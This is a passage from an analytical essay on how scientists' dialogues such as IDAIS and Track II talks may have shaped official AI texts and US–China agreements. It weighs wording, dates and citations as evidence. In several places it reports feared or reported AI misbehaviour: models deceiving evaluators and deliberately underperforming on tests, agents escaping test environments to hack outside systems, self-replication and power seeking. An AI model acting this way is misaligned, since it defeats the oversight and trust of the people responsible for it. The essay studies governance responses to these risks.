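| Compulsory shut-down of systems that cross red lines | No | Yes | No |
| A third of AI research spending for safety | No | Yes | No |

The only proposal to reach the declaration was the one with the most support elsewhere. Leading companies had promised to do it, British officials had described it in detail, and almost every expert in the survey wanted it. Its inclusion is therefore very weak evidence that the scientists influenced the governments. A clause on registration or on shutting systems down would have been stronger evidence, because fewer people were asking for those.

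Governments may have considered a stronger text and weakened it in negotiation, so the missing proposals do not show that the scientists had no effect. Only drafts or the negotiators' own accounts could show whether anyone raised those proposals.

The table also shows that the IDAIS statement was not simply taken from the organisers' guide. The guide came out after the meeting, so it is evidence of what one of the organisers was reading around that time, not of what was on the agenda. Guest and colleagues suggested that facilitators tell participants about measures like those in the guide's plan. But they also thought that dialogues work best when people have a sense of "co-creating", and they urged organisers to let participants shape the results. The statement fits that advice, since it leaves out licences, which come first in the guide's plan, and includes red lines and a spending target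 that are not in the guide.

Some of this material may have come from another text that the conveners helped write. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, warned that same month about large-scale misuse and an irreversible loss of human control, and proposed priorities for research and governance. Its 24 authors included all four IDAIS conveners and two other signatories of the statement, Gillian Hadfield and Dawn Song. TIME counted the paper as the third prominent statement by AI experts that year, after an open letter in March and a declaration on extinction risk in May. Officials following the subject would have heard from these scientists even if none of them had gone to Ditchley Park.

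### What the meeting could have added

The published statement almost certainly came too late to affect the declaration. Officials had one day to read it, agree on changes and get every other government to accept them. Work on testing was also well under way. On 30 October, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) reported how the taskforce was building an AI research team inside the British government. The print file of the new institute's founding paper, the department's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), is labelled "V3" and marked 1 pm on 1 November.

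Private contact is a more plausible route of influence. The meeting ended on 20 October, a week before the British list of practices came out and twelve days before the summit. Guest and colleagues expected much of a dialogue's influence to come from participants talking privately to the organisations they belong to. At least two signatories had good access to British officials: Bengio, who reviewed the discussion paper, and Sana Khareghani, a former head of the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence. Either could have passed on something from the meeting. But Bengio did not need to learn about testing at Ditchley Park, because he had co-written the paper on evaluation five months earlier. To credit the meeting, one would have to show that he told officials something afterwards that he had not told them before.

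Ideas could also have moved from the government to the scientists. Guest and colleagues cited the UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a partner in the IDAIS meeting, has a copy on its website. The summit's first objective was "a shared understanding of the risks posed by frontier AI". The IDAIS press release describes the participants as working towards "a shared understanding of risks from advanced AI systems". The phrase is too common to prove borrowing, but the organisers hoped their meeting would inform the summit, so they are unlikely to have ignored what the hosts wanted from it.

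The meeting was most likely to have made a difference among its Chinese participants. The papers on evaluation and regulation list no Chinese affiliations, and Guest and colleagues noted that the survey of 51 experts seemed to cover only the West and suggested that dialogues could explore whether Chinese experts favoured the same measures. Four people who worked in China, including Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, signed the IDAIS statement, and its Chinese version translates "visibility" literally. If any of them first encountered or accepted these proposals at Ditchley Park, the dialogue carried ideas from a Western literature to people whom the Chinese government might listen to.

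Even so, Chinese and Western experts also worked together outside the dialogue that month. Yao, Zhang and two other scholars at Chinese universities were co-authors of the October paper. At the summit, China joined the Bletchley Declaration but is not among the governments behind the more detailed statement on testing, which was closer to the researchers' proposal. Those governments did not need a meeting with Chinese scientists to hear about the proposal.

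## Can wording and dates show that an official text borrowed from a dialogue?

When many people already share an idea, its appearance in both a dialogue statement and an official text is weak evidence of how it got there. Shared wording can be stronger evidence. Two groups of drafters might both mention AI systems that copy themselves, but they are unlikely to choose the same odd phrase by chance, and even less likely to make the same mistake.

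### Shared mistakes as evidence of copying

Editors of ancient texts look for shared errors to work out which manuscripts were copied from which. Shared correct passages do not help, because any careful scribe would have preserved them. If two manuscripts leave out the same line or contain the same meaningless word, they probably have a common ancestor. The error must be one that two scribes would be unlikely to make separately, so ordinary spelling slips do not count.

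A shared error does not show whether one manuscript came from the other or both came from a lost third. Damage to a manuscript occasionally settles the question. A manuscript of Epictetus's *Discourses* in Oxford has a stain that hides several letters, and the other surviving copies have gaps or garbled text at the same place, so they must all descend from the Oxford manuscript.

Political scientists search laws for copied passages, which they call *text reuse*. In *Text as Policy*, Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2020) compared about 500,000 bills from American state legislatures, using a method that biologists developed to find similar stretches of genetic material. The method adds points for each word that two bills share, subtracts points for each word that differs or is missing, and picks out the stretch with the highest score. It can find a copied passage even if a few words have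 changed.

Linder and colleagues found that bills shared more text when they addressed the same policy, came from states already known to follow each other's policies, or had sponsors with similar political views. Bills by Republicans in different states also resembled each other more closely than bills by Democrats in different states did. The Republicans may have copied from each other, or an outside group may have sent them all the same model bill. Shared text can show that two bills are related without showing which of these happened.

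### How much a match is worth

An unusual phrase is better evidence of borrowing than a general idea, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a researcher starts with odds of 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%) that officials borrowed from a dialogue statement rather than drawing on a common cause. When she finds a match, she multiplies those odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the match if officials borrowed, divided by its probability if there was only a common cause.

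| What matches | Probability if officials borrowed | Probability under a common cause | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability of borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general idea | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 to 4 | 27% |
| An unusual phrase | 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 | 30 to 4 | 88% |

Officials who borrow an idea usually put it in their own words, so an unusual phrase from a dialogue would probably not appear in the official text even if they had borrowed from it. If the phrase does appear, it is much better evidence than a common phrase would be, because it would hardly ever appear without borrowing.

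The figure of 0.01 assumes that the phrase does not come from something both groups had read. If it comes from a well-known paper, officials who never saw the dialogue statement might have a 0.2 chance of using it. The ratio would then be 0.3/0.2, or 1.5, and the probability of borrowing would be 27% again. Researchers therefore need to search earlier texts for the phrase before treating it as a sign of borrowing.

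They also need to decide in advance which phrases to look for. If a statement contained 100 unusual phrases, each with a 1% chance of turning up in an unrelated text, there would be a 63% chance of at least one match (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

### What was new in the Beijing red lines

The five short prohibitions in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) are easy to compare with other texts. The scientists, who met in Beijing in March 2024, wrote that no AI system should copy or improve itself without approval, seek power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about its ability to do these things.

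All five ideas were older than the meeting. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that advanced systems with almost any goal would tend to improve themselves and acquire resources. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) discussed "power-seeking" and described tests of whether the model could replicate by itself. The May 2023 paper on model evaluation by Shevlane and colleagues covered cyberattacks, weapons, deception and self-copying.

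Companies had also adopted some of these ideas as policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, provided for testing whether models could replicate autonomously or help with dangerous weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from that December, covered cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110*, issued on 30 October 2023, included weapons, cyberattacks and deception.

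Therefore, only the wording of the red lines could identify the Beijing statement as a source. Each red line contains at least one phrase that is more distinctive than the idea behind it. The table compares these phrases with the risks listed in an official Chinese framework from September 2024 and with the examples given by the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in September 2025.

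| Red line | Distinctive wording in the Beijing statement | Chinese framework, 2024 | Global Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication or self-improvement | "without explicit human approval and assistance" | Self-replication, but not self-improvement | Both, "without explicit human authorization" |
| Power seeking | "unduly increase its power and influence" | "Seeking for external power" | No |
| Weapons | "violate the biological or chemical weapons convention" | Yes, without the conventions | Yes, with the conventions |
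| Cyberattacks | "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | Yes, but by people using AI | Yes, with different limits |
| Deception | "misunderstand its likelihood or capability" to cross the other lines | Only people misled by AI content | Only people who think they are talking to a human |

### A Chinese framework with American wording

The Chinese framework is the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) from TC260, a standards committee under China's internet regulator. The framework is not binding, but *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) says that TC260 is the country's most influential AI standards body and that its first framework led to new technical standards within months.

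None of the five distinctive Beijing phrases appears in the framework's list of risks. The passage on weapons and cyberattacks much more closely matches the American executive order's definition of a powerful "dual-use" model, which is reproduced in the *Glossary* of NTIA, an American telecommunications agency. The definition covers models that make it easier for "non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" dangerous weapons. In TC260's own English translation of the framework, AI could make it easier for "non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, and use" them. Both texts then describe attacks on "a wide range of potential targets" through automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. Both introduce the passage with risks to national security, the economy and public health, in that order.

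A simple version of the method for comparing bills awards two points for each matching word and subtracts one for each mismatch. The eight words from "for non-experts" to "use" score 13, because the only mismatch is "or" against "and". The best match between the framework's passage and the Beijing red line on weapons is "biological, and chemical weapons" against "biological or chemical weapons", which scores five.

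A translator could have taken some vocabulary from the order, but the matching sequence of subjects more probably came from the drafters. They may have used the order itself or a text that quoted it. Either way, the American order is a better-supported source for this passage than the Beijing statement. The order's definition also included models that escape human control through deception. The Chinese drafters left that out, although one of the five red lines also concerned deception.

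The framework's passage on loss of control is closer to the Beijing statement in content. The passage warns of AI "autonomously acquiring external resources, conducting self-replication", becoming self-aware and seeking power. The Beijing statement also mentions replication and power, but not self-awareness or acquiring resources. OpenAI's account of GPT-4 had already mentioned replication and resources together. So the passage matches the scientists' ideas and some of their vocabulary, but contains no phrase that was specifically theirs.

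A later edition shows what borrowing from a domestic source can look like. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, in order to strengthen security, prevent abuse and keep AI under human control. The speech is in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements compiled by MIRI, a non-profit that warns of catastrophe from superintelligent AI. Two months later, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) contained the same items in the same order. The drafters probably took them from the speech, unless both texts follow an older official formula.

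None of this excludes influence through conversation. Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao signed the Beijing statement and help lead China's AI safety association. Any of them could have persuaded an official that loss of control deserved a paragraph, and the official could have written it in her own words.

### A closer match at the Seoul summit

Ministers at the AI Seoul Summit used a phrase much closer to the Beijing statement. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for advancing AI safety, innovation and inclusivity* (2024), dated 22 May, they recognised a risk from AI systems that replicate and adapt "without explicit human approval or permission". The scientists, who had met about ten weeks earlier, had written "without explicit human approval and assistance".

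This is the best evidence from wording that the Beijing red lines reached an official text, but four shared words in a row are a small overlap. The ministers' name for the behaviour, "autonomous replication and adaptation", came from researchers who test AI models, not from the Beijing statement. An official might also have thought of the condition about approval independently, since self-copying worries people mainly when nobody has authorised it. If the chance of that were 0.05 rather than 0.01, the likelihood ratio would be 6 and the probability of borrowing would rise from 20% to 60%.

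Even if a phrase did pass from one group to the other, it might not have come from the dialogue statement. Yoshua Bengio signed the statement and chaired the scientific report that governments received at the Seoul summit. He or a colleague might have used the phrase in both places, or both groups might have found it in an earlier paper. Even if the ministers did borrow the phrase, they used it to describe a risk and did not adopt the ban that the scientists had proposed.

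### What acknowledged borrowing looks like

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is a campaign to persuade governments to agree on international red lines, not an official text. Two non-profits run it, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. Its website, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, credits Chinese and American scientists with the red line on self-replication and lists the Beijing statement among existing examples. The campaign is therefore a useful comparison, because it shows how much wording carries over when people have certainly read the source.

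The campaign's example on weapons contains something like a copyist's error. The Beijing signatories did not want AI systems to make it much easier for people to design weapons of mass destruction, "or violate" the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. The conventions are treaties between states, so the signatories probably meant that AI should not help anyone break them, but the sentence could also mean that an AI system must not itself violate them. The campaign's organisers would prohibit AI systems that facilitate the development of such weapons "or that violate" the conventions, which can only have the second, stranger meaning. This mistake is much easier to explain if somebody was adapting the Beijing sentence than if the two groups wrote independently.

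Only two of the Beijing statement's five red lines appear in recognisable wording in the campaign's examples. The examples do not mention power seeking, and their only prohibition on deception concerns systems that pretend to be human. A single case cannot establish a rate, but this one suggests that the invented figure of 0.3 for an unusual phrase is not absurdly low. It also means that the Beijing statement could have influenced an official text that repeats little of its wording.

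The red line on power seeking may have disappeared because it is hard to apply. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, raises the question of whether a system unduly increases its influence when it answers persuasively, or when it looks for more computing power to finish a harmless task. Self-replication is easier to define because a tester can observe a copy. A proposal that is easy to test is more likely to survive in any text, wherever the proposal came from.

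### What dates can settle

Dates can show that an earlier text did not borrow from a later one. The executive order came out more than four months before the Beijing meeting, so its drafters cannot have copied the red lines. The Chinese framework came out six months after the meeting, so its drafters could have copied them, but the date alone does not show that they did.

Publication dates also don't show when a text was written. The Chinese drafters described their 2024 framework as a way to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China's foreign ministry had published in October 2023. Work on the framework could have begun at any time after that, including before the Beijing meeting. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the first day's discussion ended in the agreed text of the scientists' statement. Participants are unlikely to have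 written all of it from scratch in a day, and an early draft may have reached officials before anyone signed it.

Website text is also hard to date, because site owners can change it. The Global Call's site mentions events from 2026, so its examples may have been reworded since the launch. Archived copies would show whether the closest matches were there from the start.

References inside a text can help to date it. The 2026 Chinese framework mentions models that broke out of a test environment and entered real external systems. This appears to refer to events such as the July 2026 intrusion into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) attributes to escaped OpenAI agents. If so, the drafters were still revising in July, after IDAIS's London meeting in April, and could have used that meeting's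 statement on AI-enabled cyberattacks. But the intrusion also gave them a reason to write about autonomous attacks whether or not they used the statement.

Comparing successive editions is more informative than comparing one pair of dates. The 2024 edition does not list systems that deceive their evaluators among the risks, though it came six months after the scientists made deception a red line. The 2026 edition includes models that deceive evaluators and hide their abilities, and a box beside the passage refers to industry reports of models deliberately doing worse on tests. The simplest explanation is that the drafters responded to these reports. The scientists may have used the dialogues to prepare officials to take such reports seriously, but we can't tell from the documents whether they did.

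The September 2025 edition gives supporters a better case on timing. According to The Straits Times, the drafters added a principle on preventing loss of control two months after the Shanghai dialogue dealt with that subject. But they were expanding a warning that had already appeared in 2024. Sheehan and Singer also report that the acknowledgements name leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, so the idea could have reached the drafters by many routes. Influence from the dialogue would be more plausible if a June 2025 draft lacked the principle and an August draft included it. If the June draft already contained it, the Shanghai meeting could not have been its source.

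### What translation does to wording

A translator's choice of words can create or remove a match between an official text and a dialogue. In TC260's English version of the 2024 framework, AI might attempt "to seize control from humans". China Media Project's *responding to ai risks* (2024) translates the same sentence to say it is "not ruled out" that AI will seek to "compete" for control. In China Daily's wording for the 2025 edition, AI "vying with humanity for control" is a possibility that "cannot be excluded".

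In the 2025 text, the drafters added a sudden leap in intelligence before the AI acquires resources and copies itself. Comparing only TC260's English from 2024 with China Daily's from 2025 might also give the impression that Chinese officials had softened their warning from seizing control to competing for it. The other translation suggests that they had not, because it already mentions competition, with the same note of caution, in 2024.

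Translation also complicates any comparison with a dialogue statement. One translator might render "explicit human approval" as an ordinary Chinese expression for permission, and another might translate that back into English as "authorisation". Where the dialogue published its statement in both languages, researchers should compare the Chinese version with the Chinese official text. They should also ask translators which expressions would sound unusual to a Chinese official.

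Still, the American order's sequence of non-experts, weapons and software vulnerabilities is recognisable in the Chinese framework, even after translation back into English. If the drafters had worked closely from the Beijing red lines, some similar trace would probably remain.

### Counting the proposals that nobody adopted

Organisers naturally draw attention to proposals that later appear in official texts. The Beijing statement also contains proposals that no government appears to have adopted:

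- a ban on any AI system that is able to copy or improve itself without human approval;
- access to global markets only for countries whose AI rules pass an international audit;
- multilateral agreements on highly capable AI, with enforcement mechanisms to keep the red lines;
- a duty on developers to demonstrate convincingly, for example by mathematical proof, that their systems will not cross the lines;
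- at least a third of AI research budgets for safety, from both developers and governments.

Governments have done more about another of its requests, that powerful models be registered. China's 2024 framework recommends registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning abilities pass a threshold, which resembles the scientists' proposal. But Western researchers had proposed registration in July 2023, and China already required companies to file details of some algorithms, so this match is not distinctive either.

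Governments have mostly drawn firm lines on other subjects. For example, the OECD site's post on red lines lists the European Union's bans on social scoring and subliminal manipulation. A count of matches that left out both the unused proposals and these unrelated bans would make the dialogue look more successful than it was.

Leaving out the phrases that don't match can inflate the estimated probability of borrowing. Suppose the researcher chooses five unusual phrases in advance and finds only one in the official text. The match multiplies the odds of borrowing by 30. Each miss multiplies them by 0.7/0.99, or about 0.71, because a phrase is more likely to be missing if nobody borrowed. Together, the match and the four misses multiply the odds by about 7.5, which raises the probability of borrowing from 20% to 65%. If she had reported only the match, the result would have been 88%.

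If none of the five phrases matches, as with the Chinese framework, the probability falls from 20% to about 4%. That result depends heavily on assuming that borrowers keep an unusual phrase 30% of the time. Chinese officials might avoid the language of a joint statement with foreigners, and translation might hide any phrases they kept. If borrowers kept only 5% of such phrases, finding none of the five would lower the probability only to 17%. The traces of the American order suggest that 5% may be too low, though one passage is little evidence.

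The calculation also treats each phrase as an independent test, which is probably not quite right. Officials who dislike one red line may dislike the others, and ambitious proposals fail more often than modest ones no matter who makes them. Researchers can account for these differences only by comparing many proposals, including similar ones that didn't come from a dialogue.

### What a citation proves

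A citation shows that somebody involved in writing the text knew of the source, which wording alone often does not show. But it does not show that the source changed the text. A minister might approve a rule and then ask her staff to find eminent scientists who agree with it, which is the calculating use of experts that Dunlop described.

Most citations of the Beijing statement come from people who were arguing for red lines. In an article on limits for AI behaviour, the World Economic Forum (2025) mentions that IDAIS had explored "a similar concept". That phrase presents the scientists as allies but leaves open whether the idea came from them. The Global Call's organisers list the Beijing statement alongside laws, company commitments and guidelines from 2018 to show that the call builds on earlier work. All four conveners of IDAIS also signed the call, so they were partly endorsing a reference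 to their own work.

Official drafters have political reasons for choosing whom to name. The 2024 Chinese framework names the Chinese government's own Global AI Governance Initiative as the policy it carries out. That statement of purpose does not mention the American executive order, although the order's wording is by far the closest to the framework's passage on weapons and cyberattacks. A Chinese official might likewise have borrowed from IDAIS without naming it, or cited it without borrowing anything.

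A citation is stronger evidence of influence when it supports a particular choice. If a ministry's early draft defined self-replication as making exact copies, and a later version cited the Beijing statement to include building new systems "of similar or greater abilities", the statement probably changed the rule. A general reference to the concerns of leading scientists would add little evidence, especially if the ministry had settled the rule before the scientists met.

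## Did unofficial talks bring about the US–China agreements on AI?

Where influence leaves no written record, participants may be the only source. The strongest claim by a participant comes from Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, who joined Track II talks on military AI in about 2020. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), Shanahan said this was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level".

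That is a claim of direct influence. It is easier to examine than Ya-Qin Zhang's claim for IDAIS, because it concerns one sentence that two governments agreed to on a known date.

### The route through the experts

Shanahan's claim implies a series of steps. American and Chinese experts agree among themselves that a human must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They brief officials at home, who become comfortable enough with the subject to recommend the principle to their leaders, and the leaders adopt it.

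Good evidence supports the first step. In April 2024, seven months before Lima, Hass and Kahl reported in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had reached a common understanding on this point. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed scenarios for the dialogue, said in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) that some dealt with AI and the use of nuclear weapons. She had wondered whether the two teams were ready to discuss something so frightening, and found that they were.

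Evidence for the briefings comes mostly from the American side. Shanahan takes part in a series of talks that began covering AI around 2018, before the Brookings–Tsinghua talks started. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reports that the American members of Shanahan's group met Pentagon officials before a session in Thailand in May 2024 and planned to meet them again afterwards. A former senior official in the group, who spoke anonymously, described briefing old colleagues "over a beer" and hoped the same happened in China.

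An anonymous participant also told DefenseScoop that without Track II, AI would probably not have been among the results of the Biden–Xi summit at Woodside, California, in November 2023. The participant said the subject was so complicated that officials needed help before they would recommend it to their leaders. That may be true, but officials had other reasons to take an interest. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* describes the surge of attention that ChatGPT and similar models had caused over the previous year. Both governments had also joined the Bletchley Declaration two weeks before Woodside.

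### Earlier versions of the same promise

The American government had adopted the principle well before Lima. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States made a similar promise that year in a United Nations conference paper, and called it "long-standing policy". In April 2023, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have barred federal funding for any launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control.

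American officials therefore did not need a dialogue to give them the idea. The idea may even have passed from the government to the dialogue. Colin Kahl was the Pentagon's head of policy when it published the 2022 review, and he later led the American team in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. The Pentagon had already promised human control when that team agreed on it with its Chinese counterparts.

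The wording gives the dialogue slightly more support:

| Text | Date | What humans must control |
|---|---|---|
| Paper by Britain, France and the United States | 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| Nuclear Posture Review | 2022 | The same actions, for decisions by the American president |
| Brookings–Tsinghua understanding, as Hass and Kahl describe it | April 2024 | "The final decision to use nuclear weapons" |
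| Biden–Xi statement | November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |

The earlier promises are broader than the Lima statement. They would cover an AI system that tells a president whether enemy missiles are on their way, because that information is critical to the decision. The Lima statement, like the dialogue's version, covers only the decision itself.

But others had used the narrower version too. On 2 May 2024, the State Department official Paul Dean publicly asked China and Russia to match American, British and French declarations that only humans would make decisions on deploying nuclear weapons, according to a Reuters report in The Edge Malaysia. The Brookings roadmap, written after Woodside, suggested as a "tangible early win" an understanding that only humans can make launch decisions. Negotiators could also have arrived at the narrower promise by bargaining, if China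 would not accept the broader one.

### Why China agreed

It is harder to explain why China agreed, and why it did so in November 2024. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the statement took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials were sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so an agreement with Washington would separate China's position from Russia's. If so, the negotiation began around the time of the Woodside summit or earlier, and official and unofficial talks on the subject were going on at the same time.

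Sullivan calls Track II talks valuable but says they cannot replace direct talks between governments. He does not mention them when he explains how the Lima statement came about. The newsletter aisafetychina credits the statement to the two governments' May 2024 meeting on AI in Geneva, although Sullivan writes that the meeting produced no significant results.

A few months before Lima, China seems to have turned down a similar promise. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter said that China had refused to sign a text from a Seoul meeting that ruled out using AI in nuclear launches, and asked whether and how Beijing had changed its position. Sullivan replied that he could not speak to Beijing's decision-making.

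If the reporter was right, agreement among the experts was not enough. The Chinese members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had accepted the principle by April 2024, and their government still declined to sign. Their agreement may still have been necessary, since Chinese officials might have rejected the American proposal permanently if their own experts had not told them it was harmless. Or the setting may have mattered more, since a government commits to less in one sentence of a leaders' meeting summary than by signing a detailed text with many other countries.

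MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, suggest that each government already wanted to keep humans in control for its own reasons, and that the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. This fits Sullivan's account, because governments can spend a year negotiating over whether to say publicly what both already believe. If so, the Track II experts would not have changed either country's nuclear policy, though they might have brought the joint statement forward or made it possible.

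So Shanahan could be right about China's consent, but he is probably wrong if he means that the idea came from Track II. Settling the matter would require evidence held in Beijing.

### When officials send their own ideas through a dialogue

In the same NPR report, Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, gives a second account. China broke off military talks with the United States in 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Beran recalled that American officials then used Track II dialogues to float ideas about how the talks could resume, at what level and on which topics. They took these ideas back into official channels and negotiated, and at Woodside the two presidents agreed to restart the talks.

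This resembles reverse causation, since the ideas came from officials. But the dialogue may still have mattered, because Beran's colleagues had not finished working out what to propose. If the Chinese participants had explained, for example, that their generals would refuse to attend but more junior officers might come, US officials could have changed their offer before making it formally. The level, topics or date of the official talks would then have depended on the dialogue, even though the plan to resume them did not.

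Formal channels were also working badly, so Track II talks had less competition than usual. During the 2023 spy balloon incident, the American defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a line set up for crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel cites this in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* as an example of how official arrangements can fail when governments most need them.

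NPR does not report how the Chinese participants responded to the American ideas, or whether the US government changed its proposal as a result. Beran's account is therefore good evidence that officials used the dialogues, but weaker evidence that the dialogues changed the agreement.

Officials may have sent the principle on nuclear weapons through Track II in the same way. The Pentagon officials who met Shanahan's group before it went to Thailand could have done so, but nobody has said publicly that they did.

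### The agreements of 2026

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to set up an official dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, Semafor reported. In September, American officials announced a channel for AI incidents shortly before Xi visited Washington. The visit ended without a formal agreement on AI, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

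The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

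The language on human control in Shenzhen more likely came from the Lima statement than from any recent dialogue. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings, had proposed in May that the two countries build on the statement, and Xi had called in July for keeping AI under human control. If Track II dialogue helped bring about the Lima statement, it may also have indirectly influenced later talks.

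Supporters can also point to more recent work. Kimmel cites Concordia AI's count of twelve Track II dialogues between China and the West. Several participants called for official talks before the Beijing summit. Fu Ying, who signed three IDAIS statements, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. On 12 May, Xiao Qian, a participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue from the start, proposed ways for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents, according to aisafetychina. The Americans announced the incident channel four months later.

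But Xiao's proposal was not unusual. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University published a similar one two days after hers, and governments have used hotlines for decades. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) is also unlikely to have given Chinese diplomats the idea of cooperating on AI, because experts were still discussing the text when China raised the subject. The agreement records that the experts discussed AI and proposals for more communication between the governments at a Track II meeting in Beijing on 28–31 October. China raised AI as an area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank.

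Track II dialogues also continued throughout the two years in which the governments held no official talks on AI, so the dialogues alone cannot explain why official talks became possible in May 2026. At most, they were one necessary part of a set of causes, and some other part must have changed.

### A new model alarms everyone at once

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point for official talks. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that concern about AI rose at high levels in both countries. A leading Chinese foreign policy institute cited Mythos in an essay the day before the two presidents met.

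Mythos is a plausible common cause of the dialogue statements and official agreements. The IDAIS scientists met in London ten days after the Mythos announcement and warned that non-state actors would soon gain some of the cyber capabilities of states. Less than four weeks after their meeting ended, the two governments agreed to hold talks, and Bessent said they would be about non-state actors. But an official who had never heard of IDAIS could have reached the same conclusion from the news about Mythos.

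The announcement does not explain everything, because China had raised AI with Trump the previous October. In January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had also called in Davos for official talks to resume. Mythos therefore probably made a bigger difference in Washington than in Beijing. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, noted that the Trump administration was considering a government review of new models before release, and described Mythos as apparently a "gamechanger".

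It also does not rule out a contribution from Track II. An official who suddenly needed an agenda in April 2026 could have drawn on Hass and Kahl, who had suggested cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and dangerous pathogens as subjects for official talks two years earlier. She could also have found both subjects elsewhere, such as in the American executive order of 2023.

Incidents continued after the Beijing summit. Kimmel mentions AI agents that escaped from a test environment and hacked other companies, and violent extremists who used AI to plan attacks. Governments that had seen such incidents over the summer had an obvious reason to want an incident channel by September.

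### What each government wanted anyway

The two governments may also have agreed because it was in their own interests. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the dialogue takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Neither government wants terrorists to use AI to build a biological weapon, and each could have reached that position without hearing from the other's experts.

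Some of the interests are less friendly. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat, told an audience in San Francisco in July that talks help Washington see China's successes and failures in AI and understand vulnerabilities it might exploit. Kimmel adds that either side may want talks that achieve nothing, perhaps to have something to announce after a difficult summit or to look responsible. These motives would explain why leaders announce dialogues more readily than rules. Trump said it was hard to agree on guardrails while the two countries were competing, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

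This explanation can fit almost any result, since it can attribute cooperation to the governments' interest in safety and a lack of cooperation to their interest in winning. It is more useful when it accounts for a particular choice, such as Bessent's emphasis on non-state actors, who threaten both countries. It also overlaps with the other explanations because, as Haas argued, governments often need experts to work out what their interests are. Mythos or a dialogue could have had its effect by changing what officials thought their country needed.

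### Why 2026 differed from 2024

Singer (2026) offered an explanation in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, published the day before the Beijing summit. In Geneva in 2024, the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Since then, he argued, China had invested more in AI safety, so the recognition of extreme risks was "no longer one-sided". His example was Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had developed its own tests for extreme risks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's.

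Singer convenes Track II dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts, but he attributed the change to Chinese research and more capable models. His explanation is somewhat more believable because it doesn't credit his own work, though he was also arguing for official talks and so had a reason to make their prospects look good.

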